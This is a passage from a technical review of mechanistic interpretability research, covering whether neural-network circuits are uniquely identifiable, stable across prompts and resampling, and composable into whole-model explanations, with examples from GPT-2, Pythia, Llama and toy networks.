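An earlier paper from the same group, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The networks learned simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which gave it 18 connections. A computer can check all 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subsets of those connections.

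The researchers first tried a bottom-up analysis they call "where-then-what". They looked for circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 valid readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

One circuit can have many interpretations because activations are continuous and someone must choose which values count as "true". Imagine a neuron whose activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.6 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the cut-off is 0.5 and AND if it is 0.8. Changing the cut-off may also change the interpretation of every later neuron that depends on this one.

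Their other strategy, "what-then-where", is top-down. There are several ways to compute XOR, for example:

(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where it might store the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings between algorithm and network that passed the causal tests perfectly. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. The first did not determine which circuit mattered or what it computed, and the second did not determine which algorithm the network used or where in the network it did so.

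These counts make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit is perfect if it gets those four right. A circuit with an extra idle connection also counts as a different circuit. But the team reports that many incompatible circuits remain even among the smallest faithful ones, and idle connections can't explain why different algorithms fit the same network. Researchers have also published rival accounts of small networks trained on group multiplication, a generalisation of modular addition.

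*Which Circuit is it?*, a 2026 series of online posts, examined whether harder tests would narrow the choice of circuit. The series enumerated the circuits in similar small networks trained on logic gates and again found several perfect ones. It then tested the circuits on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range. These tests could not show which of the two best circuits was the better explanation (see *poking and editing the circuits*).

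Tests that examine the inside of the network did better. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports that counterfactual tests, which check what the network would have done under other conditions, may have identified a single best set of neurons. But several versions of that circuit, with the same neurons but different connections, scored the same. Richer experiments reduced the number of candidates, as the theory predicts, but not to one, even in a network this small.

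### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

The "dead salmon" in the title of the Grenoble paper comes from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

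The Grenoble group argues that interpretability methods can produce false findings, like the brain scans that appeared to show activity in a dead salmon. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method finds a convincing explanation of what it has learned, the method or the standard of success is flawed. Sutter and colleagues, for example, used non-linear maps to align an algorithm with untrained language models.

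*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. Even a random network receives a different vector for each word, so a feature that responds to one word may be real and easy to label. But it reflects the input, not anything the network learned to compute. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a feature belongs to a learned mechanism.

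The proposed remedy is a null test. Researchers apply their method to the real network and to B copies with random weights, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels in the data, or use a partly trained version of the network. Each tests a different alternative explanation.

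The group tried the test on probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. They ran three experiments, each with 100 randomised copies of the network. In the first, probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. In the second, the probes predicted parts of speech, and only those on BERT's middle layers did better than probes on the copies.

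The third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Layers with random weights lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the probes did clearly better on the trained model than on the one with random weights, so the trained model had learned something about geography beyond what the embeddings contain. The comparison with random guessing could not have shown this, because it attributes information already in the embeddings to the later layers.

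These experiments cover only probes, which detect information in a network whether or not the network uses it. For circuits, the closest equivalent is Shi and colleagues' comparison with random circuits, which the IOI and greater-than circuits passed easily. Null tests also don't solve the problem of the two-pathway gate, because both pathways are real and comparing them with random networks would not help to choose between them. The group itself calls ruling out "dead salmon" a low bar.

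### How much a circuit changes from run to run

If several circuits fit equally well, small changes to an analysis might change which one it finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of such changes on EAP-IG. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the IOI task, the greater-than task and subject–verb agreement.

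They first made 100 new datasets for each task by drawing prompts at random from the original set, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. On average, the circuits from two of these datasets shared 56.1% of the edges found in either circuit. This overlap was about 80% when they paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones instead. Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

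Part of the variation comes from the network. When edges in GPT-2 small were patched one at a time, without approximation, the effect of a typical edge had a standard deviation of about half its average. The estimates from EAP varied more, often with a standard deviation larger than the average.

The method's settings also affected which circuit it found. On the greater-than task in Llama, two versions of EAP-IG gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges. The circuits disagreed with the model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, but their reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared only 3 edges.

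This is the study's best example of two different circuits that perform alike. On the other two tasks, the circuits in the same comparison gave a different answer from the model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so the differences between them are weak evidence about whether several good explanations exist. Méloux and colleagues point out that instability does not prove non-identifiability, because more data or better estimates might reduce the instability. They recommend that researchers report the overlap between circuits from resampled data, and tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

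### Different circuits, same computation?

Defenders of circuit analysis can reply that many of these circuits may be versions of one mechanism, just as two programmers can write the same algorithm in different code.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. The researchers used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and should continue with "D". They divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency and ran ACDC three times on each band and on a mixed control set. Doing this for five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

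The models may copy rare and common tokens in the same way, even though circuits from different frequency bands had different edges and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. Edges that appeared only in one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance by themselves. Swapping internal values between bands made no reliable difference.

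A method that never finds differences would give the same result, so the researchers checked theirs on small transformers trained to follow two rules. The networks learned to copy from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer when given another. The method found circuits in these networks that differed in function as well as structure. The researchers also warn that the usual way of testing circuits can hide such differences. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

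This is a convincing case against treating every structural difference as a new mechanism. But the 75 circuits largely shared a core, so they resemble one circuit with varying extras more than they resemble circuits A and B in the gate example.

Sun and Toneva offer a more general way to decide whether two mechanisms are the same. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test compares two models without anyone having to say what algorithm either of them uses:

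1. For each model, make a variant by altering parts outside its circuit. This should leave its algorithm unchanged.
2. Check whether the model's internal representations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other model.
3. Repeat this many times. If the two models share an algorithm, each result should be like the toss of a coin, and the score is 1. If a model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

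They tried this on their hand-built networks that detect rearrangements of the numbers 1 to 10. Four of the six algorithms sort the numbers first. These scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, and 0.01 when compared with the two algorithms that look for duplicates. On the IOI task, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier findings that each family has its own circuit.

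The score of 0.43 shows why equivalence cannot settle every dispute. Whether sorting upwards and sorting downwards are one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes. Sun and Toneva accept this and define interpretations relative to a chosen level of abstraction. At the coarsest level, where an interpretation specifies only the correct outputs, all correct networks are equivalent. The test also requires an already identified circuit, because without one researchers would not know which parts are safe to alter.

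Many of the 85 circuits for XOR may do the same thing, so it is reasonable to treat those as equivalent explanations. It is harder to treat different algorithms that fit the same network as equivalent, unless we describe them so coarsely that the difference disappears.

### Are large networks more constrained?

XOR may be too easy a task to tell us much about language models. A language model has to handle many thousands of different prompts and use the same parts for many other tasks, so fewer alternative explanations may fit its behaviour.

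The evidence so far gives little support to this hope. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a study of small networks trained on logical functions, found that larger hidden layers led to many more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with a unique circuit.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2. They used a method that learns which edges to keep. After it found one circuit for the IOI task, they ran it again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second had 1,289, with only 96 in common, an overlap of 4.1%. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. The researchers then found 20 good circuits, and the set of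 edges common to all of them kept shrinking as they added more.

The reported figures leave room for doubt about the conclusion that GPT-2 small has several mechanisms for the indirect object identification (IOI) task, each active in normal operation. The model gets some IOI sentences wrong, so a circuit that is always right may not work the way the model does. The search also adjusts the edges until the circuit succeeds, so it may combine parts that never work together in the intact model.

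The second circuit also cannot take over from the first. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance level, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. Either the 96 edges it shares with the first are crucial, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit when they run together.

The result shows that more than one circuit can reach high accuracy with few edges in a real language model, as in a toy one, but it doesn't establish how many would pass stricter tests. A better test of the idea that large networks are more constrained would require each rival circuit to match GPT-2's mistakes and its responses to interventions, as well as its right answers.

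### Simplicity and unification

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists in every field often choose the simpler one or the one that explains more. Philosophers call such qualities explanatory virtues. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) develop a set of them for mechanistic interpretability, including simplicity and unification, the ability to explain different facts with one account.

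Preferring simpler explanations helps remove idle connections and needlessly complicated readings, but training does not guarantee that a network works in the simplest possible way. Preferring the smallest circuit already failed in the two-pathway gate, and it would also select Wang and colleagues' naive IOI circuit, which omits heads that the model uses. The Grenoble group proves that no preference that treats A and B alike can choose between them, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

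Unification is more useful, in large part because a unified explanation has to fit more evidence. For example, the neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified in Llama take part in both plain addition and questions about months. An explanation that covers both tasks has to fit the results of experiments on both, while a rival that covers only addition has not been tested on the questions about months. But if a network uses separate mechanisms for similar tasks, a preference for unity would favour the wrong account, and only further interventions could reveal the mistake.

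## Does a circuit found on some prompts hold for others?

A network may use different mechanisms for prompts that people would count as one task. The usual search methods can't reveal this, because they return a single circuit for the whole dataset. EAP-IG, for example, scores every edge on every prompt, averages each edge's scores, and keeps the edges with the highest averages. The resulting circuit describes one mechanism only if the network handles all the prompts the same way.

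Suppose a model uses edge *a* on half of the prompts and edge *b* on the other half, while edge *c* has a moderate effect on all of them.

| Edge | Effect on first half | Effect on second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *b* | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| *c* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The search ranks the three edges equally and puts them in one circuit, although *a* and *b* never work together. It can also miss a rare mechanism. An edge with an effect of 1.0 on 5% of the prompts has an average effect of 0.05, so it ranks below an edge with an effect of 0.1 on every prompt.

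### Mixing two tasks on purpose

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested circuit discovery on a dataset that certainly contains two mechanisms. They mixed sums such as "10 + 50 =" with entity-binding prompts. A typical entity-binding prompt describes some medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then ends with "Box D contains the". They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured the circuit's faithfulness on new prompts from each task.

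| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. It shares 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. It therefore looks like two mechanisms joined together, which its faithfulness scores do not show.

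EAP-IG gave similar results for all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tried. In GPT-2 small, even a dataset with only 30% IOI prompts produced a circuit that was 88% as faithful on IOI as one found on IOI alone. Plain EAP showed the effect in seven of nine cases, but not for addition and entity binding, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 and 0.08. Mixing prompts can therefore hide two mechanisms in one circuit, but it doesn't always.

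### Variants of one task

Researchers may well accidentally mix prompts that a model handles by different mechanisms, even within a single task. To look for such differences, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition, and completing a repeated sequence. They compared variants that differ in one respect, such as the number of people, the order of the names, or the use of "Person X" in place of a name.

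For each pair of variants, they found a circuit on each and tested it on the other. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than the measurement noise, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
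| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some circuits scored much lower on other prompts. In one set of prompts, eight objects are in eight boxes and the question is about one of the objects. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened as the positions moved further apart, which suggests a gradual change more than a switch between two separate mechanisms.

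If one circuit works on another's prompts but the reverse fails, the first circuit's mechanism may include the second's. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two didn't work for three. Rai and colleagues therefore treat only the seven pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's prompts as strong evidence of different mechanisms.

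The totals are weak evidence about tasks in general, because 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding. The noise estimate is also incomplete, because it accounts for sampling variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that a different sample of search prompts can change the circuit considerably, so some of the smaller failures may be due to an unlucky sample.

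### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose to sort the prompts first and then search for a circuit in each group:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, record the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress each record to 20 numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to group the prompts with similar records.
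4. Run the usual search on each group.

When given prompts from a mix of tasks, the algorithm formed groups that each contained prompts from only one task. However, it divided the prompts from two tasks in GPT-2 small into seven groups, and there is no independent evidence that the model uses seven mechanisms for those tasks.

For variants of one task, Rai and colleagues fixed the number of groups in advance. In the seven pairs of variants with no transfer, the algorithm separated the variants well, with at least 87% of the prompts in groups dominated by one variant. In four of these pairs, the groups' circuits were also clearly faithful to different variants. With random groups, this happened in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

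The groups are therefore hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, and Rai and colleagues present them as such. The groups depend on the accuracy of the EAP-IG scores and on the settings of the clustering algorithm. There is also no established way to assign a new prompt to a group, so it may be unclear which circuit should explain it.

Even a clean separation between the circuits for two groups of prompts would not show that the groups use different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in five Pythia models and found that circuits for common and rare words had different edges yet transferred broadly. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject–verb agreement fall into two groups, depending on the sentence template, with almost no overlap between them. It concludes that the model uses different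 circuits for different templates, but overlap alone can't settle whether it does.

### Different signals in the same head

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. When a head attends from one word to another, they look for the signals that cause it to do so, where a signal is what one earlier component writes along one direction. They remove the most influential signals one by one until the head no longer attends to that word.

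One study found circuits on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M answer correctly, then grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, depending on whether the right name comes first or second. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording of the sentence.

GPT-2 small uses name mover head 9.9 whether the right name comes first or second in a pair, but the head receives very different signals in the two cases. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in the pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the last word, and 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". This mechanism can't work when the right name comes first. On those prompts, the signals seem to represent more general cues about repetition and parallel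 structure.

A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted better than chance. Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. The grouping of the circuits doesn't depend on the descriptions, so the evidence that the signals differ is stronger than the evidence about what the signals mean.

The same distinction appeared in Spanish, French and Portuguese translations of the task. A multilingual model used many of the same components in every language, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language. Comparing two mechanisms only by the heads they share can therefore overstate their similarity.

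### Heads that work on more than one task

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides the best evidence that a circuit can extend beyond its original prompts. The paper compares IOI in GPT-2 Medium with a task whose prompts list, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then ask for the colour of the pencil. The two tasks shared 25 (78%) of their 32 most important heads.

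In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer. The tasks differ mainly in what happens between these steps. On IOI, inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. On the colour task, different heads steer the copying heads towards the right object. The inhibition heads are also active on this task, but they act on all the colours, which doesn't help.

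GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do on IOI, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. Later heads also changed as expected from the IOI circuit. This is strong evidence, because predictions based on the circuit held for an intervention on a task that wasn't used to find it. But it shows only that these heads can work this way on the colour task, since the model doesn't use them this way without the intervention.

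Parts that recur across a task's prompts may also be parts that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit consisted of parts that recurred in the circuits for at least half of the task's prompts. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers.

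Circuits of individual neurons showed the opposite pattern. Ablating them mainly damaged performance on their own task, but a median of only 3.9% of each prompt's circuit recurred in this way. The search method also affected what a circuit contained more than the task did. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while those that EAP-IG found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

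This doesn't explain away the result on the colour task, because Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads. They also note that the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small share almost no heads.

### When both names are repeated

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit on prompts that repeat both names, like those Wang and colleagues had used to provoke mistakes in the full model. One prompt has "Mary was happy" just before "John gave a drink to". Discarding repeated names would leave no answer here, but GPT-2 small still usually gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", by a smaller margin than on ordinary prompts. The table gives the logit differences.

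| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The original circuit does better than the full model on the altered prompts, with faithfulness scores of 1.285 and 2.586. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The circuit contains a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from the second "Mary". The ablation therefore removes the information that "Mary" is repeated, and the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John" as usual. The full model has to process both repetitions.

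They then used Wang and colleagues' original method to search for circuits on the altered prompts. They found the same 26 heads and all the original edges, plus 10 or 20 new edges from the repeated "Mary". These new edges make the right answer less likely, as the repetition does in the full model. So the heads and their functions carry over to the new prompts, but the original list of edges and the simple three-step algorithm do not. It is still unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. One clue is that previous token head 2.2 mostly attends to whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary".

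### The worst prompts

A circuit is a simplified version of a model, and simplifications can fail on unfamiliar inputs. In 2023, Friedman and others showed this with small transformers trained on tasks such as matching parentheses. When they simplified the networks' internal representations, the simplified versions matched the originals closely on familiar kinds of data but less well on new kinds of structure. In some cases the simplified network failed on new structure that the original handled correctly.

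A circuit can also fail on a few prompts of the kind it was found on without much effect on its average score. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such failures by comparing three published circuits with the full models on a million combinations of prompt and comparison prompt. The table gives the KL divergence between circuit and model for prompt pairs as similar as those in the original studies.

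| Circuit | Average divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The prompts on which the IOI circuit does worst look ordinary. In one, Brandon and Rachel have fun at the garden, and the prompt ends with "Rachel gave a kiss to". The full model answers "Brandon", but the circuit answers "Rachel". The worst failures often involved a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their data contained only eight objects, which is too few to test this properly.

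The greater-than circuit held up much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was a valid end year.

### What a claim about untested prompts would need

A claim about untested prompts should first say which prompts it covers. If researchers can draw prompts at random from that population, they can put a limit on how often the circuit fails badly. Suppose they test 59 random prompts and record the largest error. The chance that all 59 miss the worst 5% of the population is

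0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

so they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the population has an error no larger than the one they recorded. To cover 99.9% of the population in the same way, they would need 2,995 prompts. The calculation gives no limit on errors in the remaining 0.1%, and it doesn't apply to prompts from outside the population.

Researchers have to test directly whether a circuit transfers to other kinds of prompt, because finding the same circuit repeatedly doesn't show that it will. Punzo and colleagues searched for their circuits for living and non-living things on three samples of prompts and got nearly the same circuit each time, with overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0, but the circuits transferred unevenly to related tasks. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit analysis, has separate checks for stability across samples and transfer to related tasks.

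No set of tests can include every kind of prompt, so a claim that a circuit holds beyond the tested prompts also needs an explanation of which changes to a prompt alter the mechanism. Researchers can test that explanation by using it to predict where the circuit will fail before they run the model. For IOI, the explanation would have to cover at least the order of the names, the number of times each occurs and the object being given.

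## Can circuits be added up to explain a whole model?

Even a circuit that works on every kind of prompt explains only one behaviour. Olah and colleagues hoped in 2020 that statements about a whole model would break down into statements about its circuits. For this to work, the circuits must cover everything the model does, including behaviours nobody chose to study, and account for nearly all of its performance. The explanation must also describe how the circuits affect one another, since they all write to the same residual stream. It must be short enough for people to use, because even a complete explanation, such as a full list of the weights, can teach them little.

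In a 2023 debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic objected that existing explanations left much of the models' performance unaccounted for. That is still true of language models, but researchers have come much closer to fully explaining the performance of very small networks.

### A network that does one thing

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a transformer that only does modular addition. It adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 60 + 70 = 130 becomes 17. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

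The network uses the Clock, the algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark later looked for in GPT-J:

1. The embedding turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. It does this for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two numbers into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), using the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)).
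4. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the five values of k.

All five cosines equal 1 when c is the right answer. One value of k would hardly be enough to identify it, as the sum 60 + 70 shows. The right answer is 17. The answer 25 is too high by 8, yet with k = 14 its cosine is cos(2π × 14 × 8 / 113), or about 0.998. Its cosines for the other four values of k are about −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five count equally, 25 gets a total of about 1.4 and 17 gets 5.

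The weights support this account. The matrix that maps the neurons to the logits can be approximated by ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each k, with an error of less than 0.55%. The predicted functions of a + b explain 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activity along these directions. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this step in GPT-J.

Nanda and colleagues then tested the account by changing the neurons' activations. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing their activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations made the network do worse than random guessing.

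This comes close to a complete account, because researchers can check every possible input and there is only one circuit to describe. But when Nanda and colleagues removed everything but the five frequencies from the logits, the loss fell by 70%. The Clock alone does the task better than the whole network, so the network must also be doing something else, even if that is only adding noise.

The network's training also shows why interactions matter. It first memorised its training pairs and only much later learned to add pairs it had not seen, a delay called grokking. From about 1,400 to 9,400 passes through the data, the Clock was forming while the memorised answers were still there. The loss was already falling when only the five frequencies were kept, but the intact network was not improving on new pairs. It improved only as training removed the memorised answers. While the Clock was forming,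 anyone predicting the network's behaviour from the circuit alone would have been wrong.

A similar network for modular multiplication was harder to explain. Earlier researchers had analysed such networks with the same waves that work for addition, found that nearly every frequency mattered, and concluded that the algorithm was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that they had used the wrong waves. Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 113. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is the remainder of 3⁸, so their product has the same remainder as 3¹², which is 2. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding the exponents, which the network does by running a Clock on them. When circuits leave part of a network's behaviour unexplained, it may be only because nobody has found the right description yet. But someone had to think of this description,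 even though the network has only one layer and performs a single operation.

Nanda and colleagues caution that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models solve harder tasks with more and larger circuits. The theory is incomplete even for small networks. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) says that fully understanding how transformers do modular addition is still challenging, particularly theoretically.

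### Trillions of paths

In a larger model, information can take an enormous number of routes from input to output. At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a route can pass through one of 12 heads or bypass them by staying in the residual stream. That makes 13 choices per layer and 13¹² routes, about 23 trillion, not counting the MLP layers or the positions in the text.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, assign each path a share of the output in such a way that the shares add up exactly. Like EAP-IG, their method moves from a baseline input to the real one in small steps. At each step it multiplies the slopes of all the connections along the path:

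contribution of a path = sum over steps of (change in the input × slope of first connection × … × slope of last connection)

By the chain rule, the sum of all the paths' contributions approaches the difference in output between the two inputs as the steps become smaller. Likewise, the contributions of all the paths through one neuron, or in any other group, sum to the contribution of that neuron or group. The definition dates from 2020, but Liu and colleagues extend it to parts of any size.

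Patching does not guarantee this, as their toy network shows. The network computes a + b − ab. Two paths carry a and b directly to the output, and two carry them through the product ab. The table gives the results for a = b = 1, where the output is 1, using a baseline of zero.

| Path | Contribution | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of keeping only this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, directly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
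| b, directly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, through the product | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| b, through the product | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If a model's output includes the product of two paths' values, adding up the effects of removing each path alone counts that product twice, while adding up the effects of keeping each path alone leaves it out. For the same reason, the effects of circuits that researchers ablate separately may not sum to the effect of ablating them together.

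Examining individual paths can also show cancellation that isn't visible in a neuron's total contribution. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found a neuron that was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". The neuron had 16,384 paths to that score, including strong positive and strong negative ones that nearly cancelled out.

Liu and colleagues find the strongest paths without listing them all by building paths one neuron at a time. For each partial path, their program calculates an upper limit on the contribution of any full path that begins with it, and always extends the partial path with the highest limit. Once a full path's contribution exceeds every remaining limit, no remaining path can be stronger. In a 12-layer network with about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths, the program found the strongest 100,000 in 11 minutes on a laptop.

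They have not yet run this search on a language model. For GPT-2 small, they estimate that a single table of slopes between two layers would take up 2.5 terabytes. They can reduce the number of paths by grouping them. In a model of a mouse retina, three of the 256 groups were enough to reproduce the pattern of light that drove one cell at one moment, with a correlation of 0.95. Without grouping, the number of important paths can be much larger. In a digit network with about 1.6 billion individual paths, half of the output came from less than 0.1% of them, or up to about 1.6 million paths.

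Because the sum is exact, it includes every contribution. But it would also be exact for a network with random weights, so it isn't evidence that anyone understands what the paths compute.

### How hard is the search in principle?

One question about a network is which is the smallest set of its neurons that gives the same answer as the whole network on a given input. Testing one set is quick, but even 300 neurons form more sets than there are atoms in the observable universe. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask whether a better method could avoid trying so many sets. For networks made only of MLP layers, they prove that many questions of this kind are intractable. Under standard assumptions, this means that no method can answer them for every network without the running time growing impractically fast as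 networks get larger. Limiting some features of the network or circuit, or accepting an approximate answer, often doesn't help.

Adolfi and colleagues also show that some more modest questions are tractable. Suppose researchers want a set of neurons that gives the right answer and includes at least one neuron necessary for that answer. They can put the neurons in any order and ablate the first half. If the answer is still right, they ablate more, and if it isn't, they ablate fewer. They keep halving the range until they find a point where ablating one more neuron changes the answer. This takes about 20 tests for a million neurons, but the remaining set may be far larger than necessary.

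The hardness results concern the worst case. Blum and Rivest proved a similar result about training in 1992. Deciding whether a network with only two hidden units can fit a given set of examples is intractable in general, yet people routinely train far larger networks. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) rightly concludes that such a proof doesn't make every practical case hard, but that the existence of a solution is no general reason to expect a search to find it. Likewise, trained networks may have a structure that makes their circuits easy to find, and fast methods such as EAP-IG may often find good ones. But if Adolfi and colleagues' assumptions hold, no fast method is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit for every network.

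An earlier proof about biological circuits has less bearing on transformers. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) shows that finding the neurons vital to a behaviour is intractable, but this is because simulating the circuits is already intractable. Signals in those circuits can loop back, whereas a transformer's signals pass through each layer once for each token, so running it takes comparatively little computation.

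### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Most circuit studies use small models. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the usual methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with the letters A to D, which requires the model to identify the right answer and then find the letter that goes with it. On a standard test, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a version with 7 billion parameters scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

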